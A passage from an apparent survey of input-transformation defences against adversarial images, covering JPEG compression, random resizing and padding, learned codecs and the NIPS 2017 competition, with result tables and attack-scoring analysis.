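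The perturbation survives rounding only if it pushes the coefficient across a rounding boundary, here 15 or 25. If coefficients were spread evenly between boundaries, a perturbation of 3 would cross one 30% of the time and change the rounded value by 10 each time, so the average change would still be 3. Rounding would then only concentrate the perturbation in fewer coefficients. JPEG removes more of it because natural images have little very fine detail, so the coefficients for fine patterns are mostly close to zero, in the middle of a wide rounding interval. With a step of 60, rounding removes any change smaller than 30 to a coefficient of zero.

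More of a perturbation survives compression when its budget ε is larger. The cosine transform preserves the sum of squares of a block's values, so changing the brightness of all 64 pixels by ε changes the coefficients by a root mean square of ε. At ε = 1 and quality 75, this change is a fifth of the smallest quantisation step, and rounding removes most of the changes. At ε = 16, the usual budget in transfer tests, it is more than three times the smallest step, and much of the coarser part of the perturbation survives.

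Rounding also obstructs attacks that use gradients. Coefficients of 23 and 23.1 both round to 20, so the derivative of the output is zero there, as it is everywhere except at the rounding boundaries, where the output jumps. Backpropagation therefore multiplies the gradient by zero at the rounding step, and no gradient information reaches the pixels. This is a very simple form of gradient masking, because harmful perturbations that push a coefficient past a boundary still exist.

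### The first test

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, noted that most image collections, including ImageNet, consist of JPEG files. A perturbation probably moves an image away from anything a JPEG file could contain, so compressing it again might bring it back. They used FGSM to generate adversarial images against OverFeat, an early ImageNet network, and compressed them at quality 75. OverFeat classified 58% of the clean validation images correctly. The last column below shows the share of the lost accuracy that compression restored.

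| ε | Accuracy under attack (%) | Accuracy after JPEG (%) | Loss restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 48 | 71 |
| 5 | 11 | 26 | 32 |
| 10 | 9 | 17 | 16 |

The decline is what we would expect from the rounding arithmetic. Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any noise of the same size would help. They took the changes that JPEG had made to each adversarial image at ε = 1, shuffled them among the pixel positions, and added them to the image. Accuracy fell to 7%, so the benefit depends on which changes JPEG makes and where. They concluded that compression was far from a solution, given that even their largest perturbations were barely visible.

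### Retraining and the price in clean accuracy

Stronger compression removes more of the perturbation but also damages the picture. In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) tried to offset this damage by retraining the classifier on compressed images, which they called vaccination. They trained nine networks, one for each JPEG quality from 100 down to 20 in steps of 10, ran each network on the image at all nine qualities, and combined the 81 predictions by vote. On CIFAR-10, FGSM images with ε = 0.02 cut the original network's accuracy from 82.9% to 29.0%, and the vote raised it to 79.6%. On German traffic signs, with ε = 0.08, the vote raised accuracy from 41.0% to 73.4%. Accuracy on clean images did not fall on either dataset. However, the attacks were computed on the original network only and did not take the vaccinated networks or the compression into account.

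A year later the same group scaled the idea up to ImageNet. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018), in *SHIELD*, used four retrained networks and compressed each 8 by 8 block at a quality drawn at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80, so that an attacker could not know which steps would apply. They compared it with plain JPEG in front of an unchanged 50-layer ResNet, on all 50,000 validation images. The figures are accuracies in per cent, with ε = 4 for both attacks:

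| Defence | Clean | I-FGSM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 75.0 | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| Quality 90 | 74.8 | 55.2 | 45.1 |
| Quality 80 | 74.2 | 57.9 | 46.7 |
| Quality 70 | 73.6 | 59.5 | 48.0 |
| Quality 60 | 73.0 | 60.7 | 49.3 |
| Quality 50 | 72.3 | 61.5 | 50.5 |
| Quality 40 | 71.5 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
| Quality 30 | 70.1 | 62.5 | 53.5 |
| Quality 20 | 67.7 | 62.4 | 55.8 |
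| SHIELD | 72.1 | 65.6 | 59.3 |

Plain JPEG lowers clean accuracy by 1.4 points at quality 80, 3.3 at quality 50 and 7.9 at quality 20. Shin and Song found larger drops with a ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell from 70.7% without compression to 66.3% at quality 75, 64.7% at quality 50 and 60.2% at quality 25. Their images were smaller (224 pixels across instead of 299), so each 8 by 8 block covered more of the object. This may explain part of the difference, but the networks and test images also differed.

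Accuracy against I-FGSM jumps from 7.5% to 52.5% at quality 100, which is surprising because the quantisation steps there are about 1, so rounding can do very little to a perturbation of 4. Das and colleagues (2017) saw a similar jump against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They suggested that it came from halving the colour resolution, which they did at every quality. If they are right, part of the JPEG defence is simply colour blurring.

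FGSM is the weaker attack on the undefended network but the stronger one when JPEG compression is added. The same reversal appears in transfer tests between networks. Adding compression in effect gives the attacker a slightly different network to fool from the one used to create the attack.

*SHIELD* also makes the headline claim that compression removed up to 98% of attacks. That figure is for DeepFool, whose perturbations were less than a twentieth as large as those of I-FGSM in the table. By the same calculation, SHIELD restored 85% of the accuracy lost to I-FGSM and 71% of that lost to FGSM. At ε = 8, the largest value Das and colleagues tested, its accuracy under FGSM fell to 48.6%.

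They also tested transfer. After JPEG compression, Inception v4 correctly classified 71.0% of FGSM images made on the 50-layer ResNet, compared with 80.2% of clean images when undefended. But they did not report its accuracy on the same adversarial images without compression. Many of those images might have failed to transfer anyway, so the result cannot be credited to JPEG.

### JPEG against other transformations

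Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, compared JPEG at quality 75 with four alternatives: random cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colour levels, total variation minimisation, and quilting. Total variation minimisation keeps a random half of the pixels and reconstructs the smoothest image that agrees with them. Quilting rebuilds the image from 5 by 5 patches chosen from a million clean ones, which removes every pixel the attacker changed.

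Retraining ResNet-50 on transformed images made all the transformations except cropping, which was already part of ordinary training, much more effective against adversarial images made on the original network. Guo and colleagues then gave the attacker the retrained networks but not the transformations. With three of the transformations, the networks still classified up to 50% of the adversarial images correctly. JPEG and colour reduction became weak defences, so much of JPEG's earlier success had depended on the attacker using the original network instead of the retrained one.

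Guo and colleagues also compared their defences with the released ensemble adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2. Under I-FGSM, that network's accuracy was 5.1%, compared with 33% to 44% for cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting. Under FGSM, the adversarially trained network did better, with 69.2% compared with 31% to 50% for the others. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured their own methods, because the attacker had full access to the adversarially trained network while the transformations remained hidden.

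They advised that a good transformation should be random and non-differentiable. Both properties make adversarial examples harder to find, but neither necessarily reduces their number. Non-differentiability also doesn't stop attacks that work without gradients, one of which later reduced a JPEG-defended model's accuracy to 0%.

### Computing gradients through JPEG

Shin and Song removed the obstacle more directly. Every step of JPEG except rounding is already differentiable, so they replaced rounding with

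$$\mathrm{round}_{approx}(x) = \mathrm{round}(x) + (x - \mathrm{round}(x))^3$$

In the worked example, x = 2.3 gives 2.027, so the coefficient decodes as 20.27 instead of 20. The approximation is off by at most 0.125 before multiplication by the step. Its derivative is 3(x − round(x))², which is 0.27 at x = 2.3, zero at whole numbers, and close to 0.75 near a rounding boundary. The gradient is therefore largest for coefficients that a small perturbation can push over a boundary, which is where JPEG amplifies the perturbation.

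They put this approximate JPEG in front of a ResNet-50, computed attacks on the combination, and tested the images against a real JPEG encoder. These are accuracies in per cent over 1,000 images, for I-FGSM at ε = 3:

| Attack computed on | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.7 | 66.3 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| The network alone | 0.2 | 9.5 | 30.4 | 44.2 |
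| JPEG at quality 50 | 23.3 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 45.9 |
| All four settings together | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 10.6 |

An attack tuned to one JPEG quality defeats the defence almost completely at that setting but transfers badly to others, doing no better against quality 25 than an attack that ignored JPEG. The attack in the last row combines the gradients from all four settings, giving more weight to those where the loss is still low. It works at every setting and is only slightly less effective than an attack tuned to the exact quality. The gain was even larger for targeted attacks, which must produce one chosen wrong label. At ε = 7 and quality 25, their success rate rose from 0.1% to 69.1%.

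With a larger perturbation budget, the attacker hardly needed to adapt to JPEG compression. Plain FGSM at ε = 9, computed without accounting for the compression, reduced accuracy to 8.8% at quality 75 and 16.9% at quality 25. This attacker had the network's weights, so a transfer attack would be less effective.

Das and colleagues objected that Shin and Song had tested only 1,000 images and that choosing the JPEG quality at random might still stop the attack. The sample size matters little for differences this large. The second objection was fair, since nobody had yet tried the attack on SHIELD. But the attack already works at several qualities at once, so it seems likely to work against a random choice among four.

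In *Differentiable JPEG*, Reich, Debnath and colleagues (2024) refined the approximation. They found that earlier versions omitted some of the limits and roundings in real JPEG, such as the rounding of the quantisation table, and that these omissions mattered most under strong compression. Their version models these steps and comes closer to real JPEG by 3.47 decibels on average and by as much as 9.51 under strong compression, reducing the mean squared error by factors of roughly 2 and 9.

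Another approach keeps real JPEG when computing the output and approximates only the gradient. The simplest approximation, the straight-through estimator, computes the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged. By contrast, *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) uses Shin and Song's formula for both the output and the gradient, so its attack never runs real rounding while making the image. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) uses the straight-through estimator to add perturbations to personal photographs that disrupt deepfake generators. With gradients available, the optimiser moves the perturbation into the coarse and medium patterns that survive compression.

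An attacker who doesn't know the quality setting can also search for it. Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos (2025), in *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*, combine such a search with a differentiable JPEG and report that this succeeds more often than earlier JPEG-resistant attacks with the same amount of perturbation. *CAA Toward Camouflaged and Transferable Adversarial Examples* describes images that become adversarial only after the target scales or JPEG-compresses them, and reports an average fooling rate of up to 96.3% on robust models.

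### Learned compression

Newer codecs replace the cosine transform with neural networks trained to compress images. Some also learn to fill in plausible detail, such as leaf texture, where compression has removed the original. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner et al., 2025) tested two learned codecs, ELIC and HiFiC, alongside JPEG at quality 25 on ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. All three kept accuracy above 96% against I-FGSM at ε = 8 computed on a ResNet-50 without the codec. When the attack used gradients through the codec, accuracy fell to 21% with JPEG, 29% with ELIC and 20% with HiFiC.

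Compressing the image several times seemed to be a much stronger defence. After five rounds of JPEG, accuracy was above 90% even when the attack passed gradients through every round. A few months later, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, attributed most of this gain to gradient masking. Accuracy dropped significantly when they computed the attack's gradients through fewer rounds than the defence used.

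*Keep It Real* reports a far more demanding test, using the full ImageNet validation set and attacks designed for each codec. The table shows some of the ResNet-50 accuracies, in per cent, under a ten-step PGD attack at ε = 8. For the last column, the attacker trained a separate neural network to imitate the codec and took the gradients from that network.

| Codec | Clean | Attack ignores codec | Gradients through codec | Gradients from imitation |
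|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3 | 60.8 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 27.2 | 78.7 | 0.02 |
| ELIC | 60.0 | 57.6 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 56.8 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 44.1 | 8.6 | 12.1 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 57.4 | 23.9 | 26.6 |

JPEG appears to be a good defence in the third column but has almost no effect in the last. Hyperprior, a learned codec, appears immune to an attacker with full access, yet an attacker who ignores the codec does considerable damage. The adversarially trained Inception v3 showed the same warning sign. Räber and colleagues confirmed that Hyperprior's gradients were of little use to the attacker by replacing them with random numbers, which made almost no difference to the attack.

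Their main claim is that realistic detail gives real robustness. CRDR allows a direct test because one network can produce output with more or less realism. The more realistic setting did better under every attack they tried on both, but its advantage depends partly on how long the attack runs. On a subset of 5,000 images at ε = 8, raising the number of steps from 10 to 400 cut accuracy from 24.4% to 6.5% with high realism and from 8.6% to 1.5% with low realism. At ε = 4, accuracy after 400 steps was still clearly higher with high realism, at 19.2% against 7.7%. Realism therefore seems to make attacks harder at small perturbation budgets, but at ε = 16 the same attack reduced accuracy to only 1.3%. The codec also did not strengthen other defences, since it lowered the accuracy of all eleven adversarially trained networks they tried it on.

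### The quality setting in attack scores

Researchers have not settled on one JPEG quality setting. Dziugaite and colleagues and Guo and colleagues used 75, Shin and Song used 25, 50 and 75, and Räber and colleagues chose 25 for their first study after trying eight settings. The table gives results from those trials, which show how much the choice can affect accuracy. It lists accuracy in per cent on the ten easy classes under I-FGSM at ε = 12, computed on each network without taking JPEG compression into account. The last column is for a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

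| JPEG quality | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, attacked | ViT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 99.8 | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| 75 | 99.7 | 62.2 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 99.7 | 91.1 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 99.6 | 97.2 | 26.4 |
| 10 | 98.5 | 97.7 | 85.4 |
| 5 | 93.1 | 92.9 | 89.6 |

Counted over all images, the success rate of one attack on one ResNet-50 falls from 91.5% at JPEG quality 95 to 2.3% at quality 10. At quality 75, the rate is 37.8% on the ResNet and 99.4% on the transformer. A success rate against "JPEG" therefore means little unless the paper states the quality setting and the classifier.

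Without those details, two attacks in the same table are still comparable if they faced the same setting, but readers can't compare their scores with another paper's or tell whether the compression was strong enough to be an obstacle. Clean accuracy after compression also matters, especially at low quality settings. Saving adversarial images as JPG instead of PNG adds a hidden round of compression, which applies this defence before the images reach any target.

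## Random resizing and padding as a defence

JPEG compression at a fixed quality changes an image the same way every time, so an attacker who knows the setting can compute its effect on a perturbation. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tried to make the effect unpredictable by randomly resizing and padding the image each time the network classifies it. This defence, random resizing and padding (R&P), can be added in front of an existing network without retraining.

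### The two layers and the number of patterns

For an image of 299 by 299 pixels, the defence does the following:

1. Draw a whole number r from 299 to 330, and resize the image to r by r.
2. Place the result at a random position in a frame of 331 by 331 pixels, and fill the rest with zeros.

The unchanged network then classifies the 331-pixel image. An image of side r fits into the frame at 332 − r horizontal positions and as many vertical ones. Writing k for 332 − r, which runs from 33 down to 2, the number of patterns is

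$$\sum_{r=299}^{330} (332-r)^2 = \sum_{k=2}^{33} k^2 = \frac{33 \cdot 34 \cdot 67}{6} - 1 = 12{,}528$$

This count overstates the variety, because the patterns are not equally likely. If the size is chosen uniformly at random, and then the position, each of the four patterns at r = 330 has a 1 in 128 chance of being drawn, while each of the 1,089 patterns at r = 299 has a 1 in 34,848 chance. Many patterns also differ from another by only a one-pixel shift.

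### Why a perturbation depends on the pixel grid

A gradient attack raises or lowers each pixel separately, based on how the network's filters line up with the pixels. Enlarging an image from 299 to 315 pixels disturbs this alignment. A detail at the left edge stays where it was, one in the middle moves by 8 pixels, and one at the right edge moves by 16. Depending on the method, resizing also repeats some rows and columns or blends neighbouring pixels. Blending a pixel that the attacker raised by ε with one lowered by ε cancels both changes. Padding keeps the pixel values but shifts them, which can change how they line up with filters that move across the image two pixels at a time. The photograph stays recognisable because its shapes extend over many pixels.

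Xie and colleagues tested how small a change in an image's size or position is enough to defeat an attack. They enlarged 500 images to 330 pixels, which leaves four possible positions in a 331-pixel frame. For the padding test, they computed attacks on three of the positions and tested the attacked images in the fourth. For the resizing test, they computed attacks at 330 pixels and tested the attacked images at 331. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary Inception v3 in per cent. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool are both iterative attacks that look for a very small perturbation instead of using a fixed ε.

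| Attack | Padding: attacked positions | Padding: new position | Resizing: attacked size | Resizing: new size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 34.5 | 38.8 | 36.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepFool | 0.9 | 97.2 | 2.6 | 99.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.8 | 70.2 | 2.6 | 97.8 |

The table can't show whether padding or resizing protects better, because the padding attack had three patterns to work with and the resizing attack only one. But the resizing test involves no randomness, and its results are about as good as those of the full defence against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence (52.4% for FGSM and 96.9% for Carlini-Wagner). Against that attacker, most of the protection seems to come from changing the grid, and very little from randomness.

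### Three levels of attacker knowledge

The main experiments tested four networks: Inception v3, a 101-layer ResNet v2, Inception-ResNet v2 and the ensemble adversarially trained IncRes-v2ens. They used 5,000 ImageNet images that all four networks classified correctly. Xie and colleagues ran the random defence three times and averaged the results. With the random resizing and padding layers, accuracy on clean images was 97.3% for Inception v3, 98.3% for the ResNet, 99.3% for Inception-ResNet v2 and 99.2% for IncRes-v2ens.

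All three attackers had the network's weights. The first was unaware of the layers and computed the attack on the network alone. The second knew of the layers and computed the attack using one fixed pattern, with the image at its original size in the centre of the frame. The third attacked 21 patterns together: five image sizes from 299 to 331, each placed in the four corners and the centre, except the largest, which fits in only one position. This last test used only 500 of the images because it required so much computation. The figures are accuracies in per cent, and the "no layers" column shows the bare network under the unaware attack.

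| Network and attack | No layers | Unaware | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3, FGSM, ε = 2 | 33.2 | 65.1 | 63.8 | 41.2 |
| Inc-v3, FGSM, ε = 10 | 33.0 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 32.8 |
| Inc-v3, DeepFool | 0.0 | 98.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 |
| Inc-v3, Carlini-Wagner | 0.0 | 96.9 | 97.4 | 62.9 |
| IncRes-v2ens, FGSM, ε = 2 | 84.4 | 95.7 | 96.4 | 88.9 |
| IncRes-v2ens, FGSM, ε = 10 | 90.2 | 94.3 | 95.2 | 87.9 |
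| IncRes-v2ens, DeepFool | 0.2 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 93.5 |
| IncRes-v2ens, Carlini-Wagner | 0.9 | 98.8 | 99.1 | 86.1 |

The defence's best results are against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, but this is partly because these attacks are fragile. They move the image only just across the decision boundary, so almost any disturbance may move it back. Xie and colleagues' appendix supports this reading: randomly shifting the hue, which moves no pixels, raised Inception v3's accuracy from 0% to 95.0% under DeepFool and to 72.1% under Carlini-Wagner. Under FGSM at ε = 10, the same shift raised accuracy only from 33.0% to 36.4%. Resizing and padding did better than the hue shift in all three cases, so changing the pixel grid adds some protection. Still, the FGSM results are a better guide to how the defence would perform in the usual transfer tests, where attacks use a fixed perturbation budget of 16.

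In some rows, the choice of network affects accuracy more than the random layers do. Under the unaware FGSM attack at ε = 10, the defence scores 52.4% with Inception v3 and 94.3% with IncRes-v2ens, but IncRes-v2ens scores 90.2% without the added layers, so the layers contribute only about four points. The bare network's accuracy under FGSM also rises with the budget, from 84.4% at ε = 2 to 90.2% at ε = 10. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists this kind of result among the signs of masked gradients, since a larger budget should never make an attack less successful. As with JPEG, a success rate against "R&P" is therefore hard to interpret unless the network is named. Xie and colleagues used IncRes-v2ens in their NIPS 2017 competition entry, which came second of 107 defences.

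### Whether an attacker must beat every pattern

Xie and colleagues wrote that the strongest attack would consider all 12,528 patterns, and called it "computationally impossible". They argued that searching for an image that fools the classifier under every pattern at once would take extremely long and might never converge.

Their own results suggest the opposite. When the attacker used 21 patterns, fewer than 0.2% of the total, FGSM at ε = 10 reduced the defended Inception v3's accuracy to 32.8%, the level of the undefended network. On the defended ResNet, moving to 21 patterns reduced accuracy from 46.1% to 21.7%, compared with 20.4% for the undefended network. Attacks computed on a few patterns evidently often work on the others too.

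The argument also assumes that the attacker has to treat each pattern as a separate obstacle. An attacker can instead raise the average loss over random patterns t:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[J(t(x+\delta),\, y)\big], \qquad \nabla_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_t[J] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_\delta J(t_j(x+\delta),\, y)$$

At each step the attacker draws m patterns and averages their gradients. The error of this estimate depends on m and on how much the gradients vary between patterns, but not on how many patterns exist. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. Athalye and colleagues used this approach to reduce the defended Inception v3's accuracy to 0%.

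Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that the attack works without averaging over several random patterns at each step. The original attack used 1,000 steps of 30 patterns, or 30,000 gradients. They used one pattern per step, and the attack still succeeded on every image with 200 steps, or 200 gradients. Those steps can have used at most 1.6% of the possible patterns for any image. Gao and colleagues explain that an iterated attack already averages over the randomness, because each step adds to a perturbation that earlier steps shaped under other patterns.

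Both re-tests used plain Inception v3, so they don't cover random resizing and padding combined with IncRes-v2ens. But there is little reason to expect that combination to resist attack, since Carlini-Wagner alone reduced IncRes-v2ens without resizing and padding to 0.9% accuracy.

Averaging does help when a defence is more random. Gao and colleagues also attacked randomised smoothing, which adds strong noise to many copies of the image and takes a vote. Targeted attacks using 1,000 gradients succeeded 40.3% of the time with 100 steps of ten draws each, and 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one draw each.

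### Scoring an attack on a random target

Against an ordinary network, an adversarial image either works or doesn't. Against a random defence it works with some probability. Let p_i be the chance that the target classifies adversarial image i correctly on one draw. For N images, a single run then has

$$\text{expected accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{4N}$$

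In a single run on 1,000 images, the defence's randomness gives the score a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points, so a one-point difference between two attacks may be chance. Xie and colleagues averaged three runs, which lowers this limit to 0.4 points for their 5,000-image tests and 1.3 points for their 500-image tests. The score also includes errors the attack didn't cause, since the resizing and padding layers alone make Inception v3 misclassify 2.7% of the images.

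Repeated runs remove the noise but do not determine what should count as a success. The table gives the chance, in per cent, that an attack on a single image counts as successful under each of four rules. The last column assumes that the defence takes a majority vote over 101 draws and that all the wrong draws agree on one label.

| Chance of a correct answer per draw | One draw | Wrong at least once in ten | Wrong all ten times | Wrong by majority vote |
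|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 65 | <0.1 | <0.1 |
| 60 | 40 | 99 | <0.1 | 2 |
| 40 | 60 | >99.9 | 0.6 | 98 |
| 10 | 90 | >99.9 | 35 | >99.9 |

The rules can give opposite results for the same image. In the second row, an attack that almost certainly succeeds when the attacker may try ten times would almost certainly fail against a vote. Athalye and colleagues checked their result under the strictest rule, counting an attack as successful only if the defence misclassified the image all ten times, and still reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

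Which rule is right depends on how people would use the defence. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly, for instance to get past a filter. If the defence answers correctly with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it does so N times in a row is p to the power N, which shrinks with every attempt unless p is 1. Repetition doesn't help this attacker if the defence always uses the same random choices. *Stochastic Security* (2020) instead defines the defended classifier as its average output over all random choices, which makes it deterministic in principle. An attacker should then draw enough samples to estimate that average before declaring success.

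Xie and colleagues used one draw per answer in their main tables. Their competition entry averaged the predictions from 30 draws, narrowed the sizes to 310 to 330 pixels, and mirrored the image half the time. The narrower range leaves 3,794 patterns, or 7,588 with the mirror images. In their tests on IncRes-v2ens, averaging more draws helped slightly on clean images and against the two weaker attackers. When the attacker used 21 patterns, averaging helped against iterated attacks but hardly at all against FGSM. We would expect this if many of the iterated attacks' images fooled the defence on fewer than half the draws.

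The number of random draws can change published results considerably. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) studies defences that clean an image with a random generative process before classifying it. Tests with a single cleaning were highly unstable. Re-scoring the images from one earlier attack with 50 cleanings each gave the defence substantially higher accuracy than the original test had.

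Standard attack software can also overstate the robustness of a random defence, because it often stops at the first misclassification. That misclassification may depend on a single random draw, and the classifier may then label the same image correctly on the next one. In one test in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, the AutoAttack suite left a random defence with 85.5% accuracy, while an attack that kept increasing the average loss left it with 6.3%.

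### Larger and more varied randomness

After attackers defeated random resizing and padding, researchers tried adding more randomness. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), from 2019, applies a random selection of noise, blurs, colour changes, crops and other operations in random order. Its developers reported that it was 24 times as accurate under attack as earlier defences.

*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* traces much of that result to a weak test. Some of BaRT's operations have no useful gradient, so the original test replaced them with small neural networks trained to imitate those operations. Each output pixel in these networks could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 pixels away, so the networks couldn't imitate a crop that moves pixels much farther. On Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, a rebuilt BaRT kept 52.3% accuracy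 at ε = 16 when the attack used gradients from such networks, but only 25.2% when it used exact gradients wherever they existed.

The same paper then tuned a random defence to be as strong as possible, using only operations with proper gradients. Its accuracy was 70.8% under the usual averaging attack but 6.3% under the paper's improved attack, which used a different loss, a method for smoothing noisy gradients, and a technique from transfer attacks. The transfer technique makes sense here because every random draw turns the defence into a slightly different network, so even an attacker with full access computes the perturbation on some networks and needs it to work on others. A network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method, with no randomness, kept 37.1% accuracy on the same images, though its clean accuracy was lower (78.3% against 89.0%).

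Gao and colleagues argue that random transformations have a more fundamental problem than weak testing. If a network gives the same answer for an image under every random transformation, the transformations can't protect it, because attacking the defended network is the same as attacking the undefended one. But the defender needs that consistency for good clean accuracy. When they retrained networks on images transformed by up to six BaRT operations, clean accuracy rose above 90% and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. By this argument, resizing and padding could never have offered much protection, because they reduce clean accuracy so little.

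They illustrate the trade-off with a classifier that sorts single numbers into two classes, centred on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker may move each number by 1. The defence adds random noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. "Robust accuracy" is the percentage of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. The last column gives the product of the two accuracies.

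| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct under attack, of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 59.4 | 50.0 |
| Random noise | 71.1 | 70.4 | 50.0 |
| Random noise, boundary refitted | 76.0 | 65.8 | 50.0 |
| Refitted, majority vote over many draws | 84.1 | 59.4 | 50.0 |

The classifier is right under attack on exactly half of all inputs in every row. The defence appears to add 11 points of robustness only because the noise causes errors on some inputs before the attack, and the robustness figure leaves those inputs out. The exact equality holds only for an attack of this size, but the example shows how a defence that causes clean errors can look better when robustness is measured only on images the classifier gets right before the attack.

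Lucas and colleagues tested three defences with their random choices frozen. For randomised smoothing, the frozen and random versions were about equally robust to white-box attacks once they used around five noisy copies. DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model (a type of image generator), kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise each time, 83% when it alternated between two fixed noise patterns, and 67% with one. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the noise removal. Their broader claim that freezing a defence doesn't weaken it fits smoothing better than DiffPure, where the drop of 21 points is still large.

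Gao and colleagues accept that random transformations hinder an attacker who can send only a few queries and doesn't know which transformations the defence applies. In white-box tests, the older results still hold. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks at ε = 4 reduced the accuracy of both JPEG and BaRT to nearly zero on four models.

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shifts the image as random padding does, but uses a fixed set of shifts. It moves the image by every whole-pixel offset up to a small limit, shifts the network's internal features back into line, and averages them. With a limit of three pixels in each direction, this takes 49 passes through the network. On a CIFAR-10 network that adversarial training had already made fairly robust, the method raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD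 attack from 48.2% to 56.1%. When the attacker knew the method and computed gradients through every shift, accuracy was 53.6%, so about two-thirds of the gain remained.

Lao and colleagues also credit the defence with making the informed attack take eight times as long. *MOAT* (2026) makes a similar argument for using random resizing in front of vision transformers to stop attacks that slow the network down. The resizing adds less than 1% to the computation, while an attacker would supposedly need many gradient samples per step to get around it. Athalye and colleagues reject this reasoning because a defence that takes ten seconds to break instead of one is no more robust. The attacker may not even need the extra computation, since Gao and colleagues broke the original resizing defence with one sample per step.

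## The NIPS 2017 competition that made these defences shared targets

In most of the tests described so far, the people who proposed a defence also chose the attacks to try on it. Conversely, when researchers test a new attack, a high success rate may only mean that the defence was weak or badly implemented. Google Brain therefore organised a competition for the 2017 NIPS conference in which independent teams wrote the attacks and defences, and the organisers ran them all against each other. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules, the results and several leading entries.

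### Rules, images and scores

The competition had three tracks. Non-targeted attacks had to cause any wrong label, targeted attacks had to cause a specified wrong label, and defences had to label the attacked images correctly. The competition ran from 4 July to 1 October 2017, with three optional development rounds before the final. The final round drew 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

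Attack programs could not query the defences. They also did not receive the true labels, so the second-placed team used another classifier's prediction instead. Defenders did not know which attacks they would face. But both sides could download the same public networks, and attackers could guess which ones the defenders would use.

The organisers collected photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset, so that nobody would have trained or tuned on them. They labelled the photographs with an ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They released 1,000 for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final. The development images are the ImageNet-compatible set that most later attack papers use.

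The competition images are easier to classify than ImageNet's own. IncRes-v2ens classified 97.9% of the clean test images correctly, compared with 79.8% on ImageNet, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* says that easy images were chosen deliberately. In *CAAD 2018*, their account of a follow-up contest, Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) found that Inception v3 misclassified only 3.1% of the development images, compared with about 22% on ImageNet. Because these networks make so few errors on clean images, the success rates of attacks on them depend much less on whether all images are counted or only those the network classified correctly before the attack.

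For each batch of 100 images, the organisers drew the perturbation limit ε at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16, gave it to the attack, and clipped the attack's output to that limit. Each program had 500 seconds per batch, so attackers had to choose between more surrogate networks and more steps.

An attack earned one point for each image that fooled a defence, and a defence earned one for each image it classified correctly. For a set of attacks A, a set of defences D and N images with true labels $y_k$, the scores of a non-targeted attack a and a defence d were

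$$S(a) = \frac{1}{|D|N}\sum_{d\in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[d(a(x_k)) \neq y_k], \qquad S(d) = \frac{1}{|A|N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[d(a(x_k)) = y_k]$$

A targeted attack scored only when the defence returned the target label. Set A contained both targeted and non-targeted attacks. Programs that crashed or ran out of time on any image did not count towards the other side's scores. Dividing the published point totals by the final scores shows that 145 attacks and 105 defences counted.

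### From leading entry to common base

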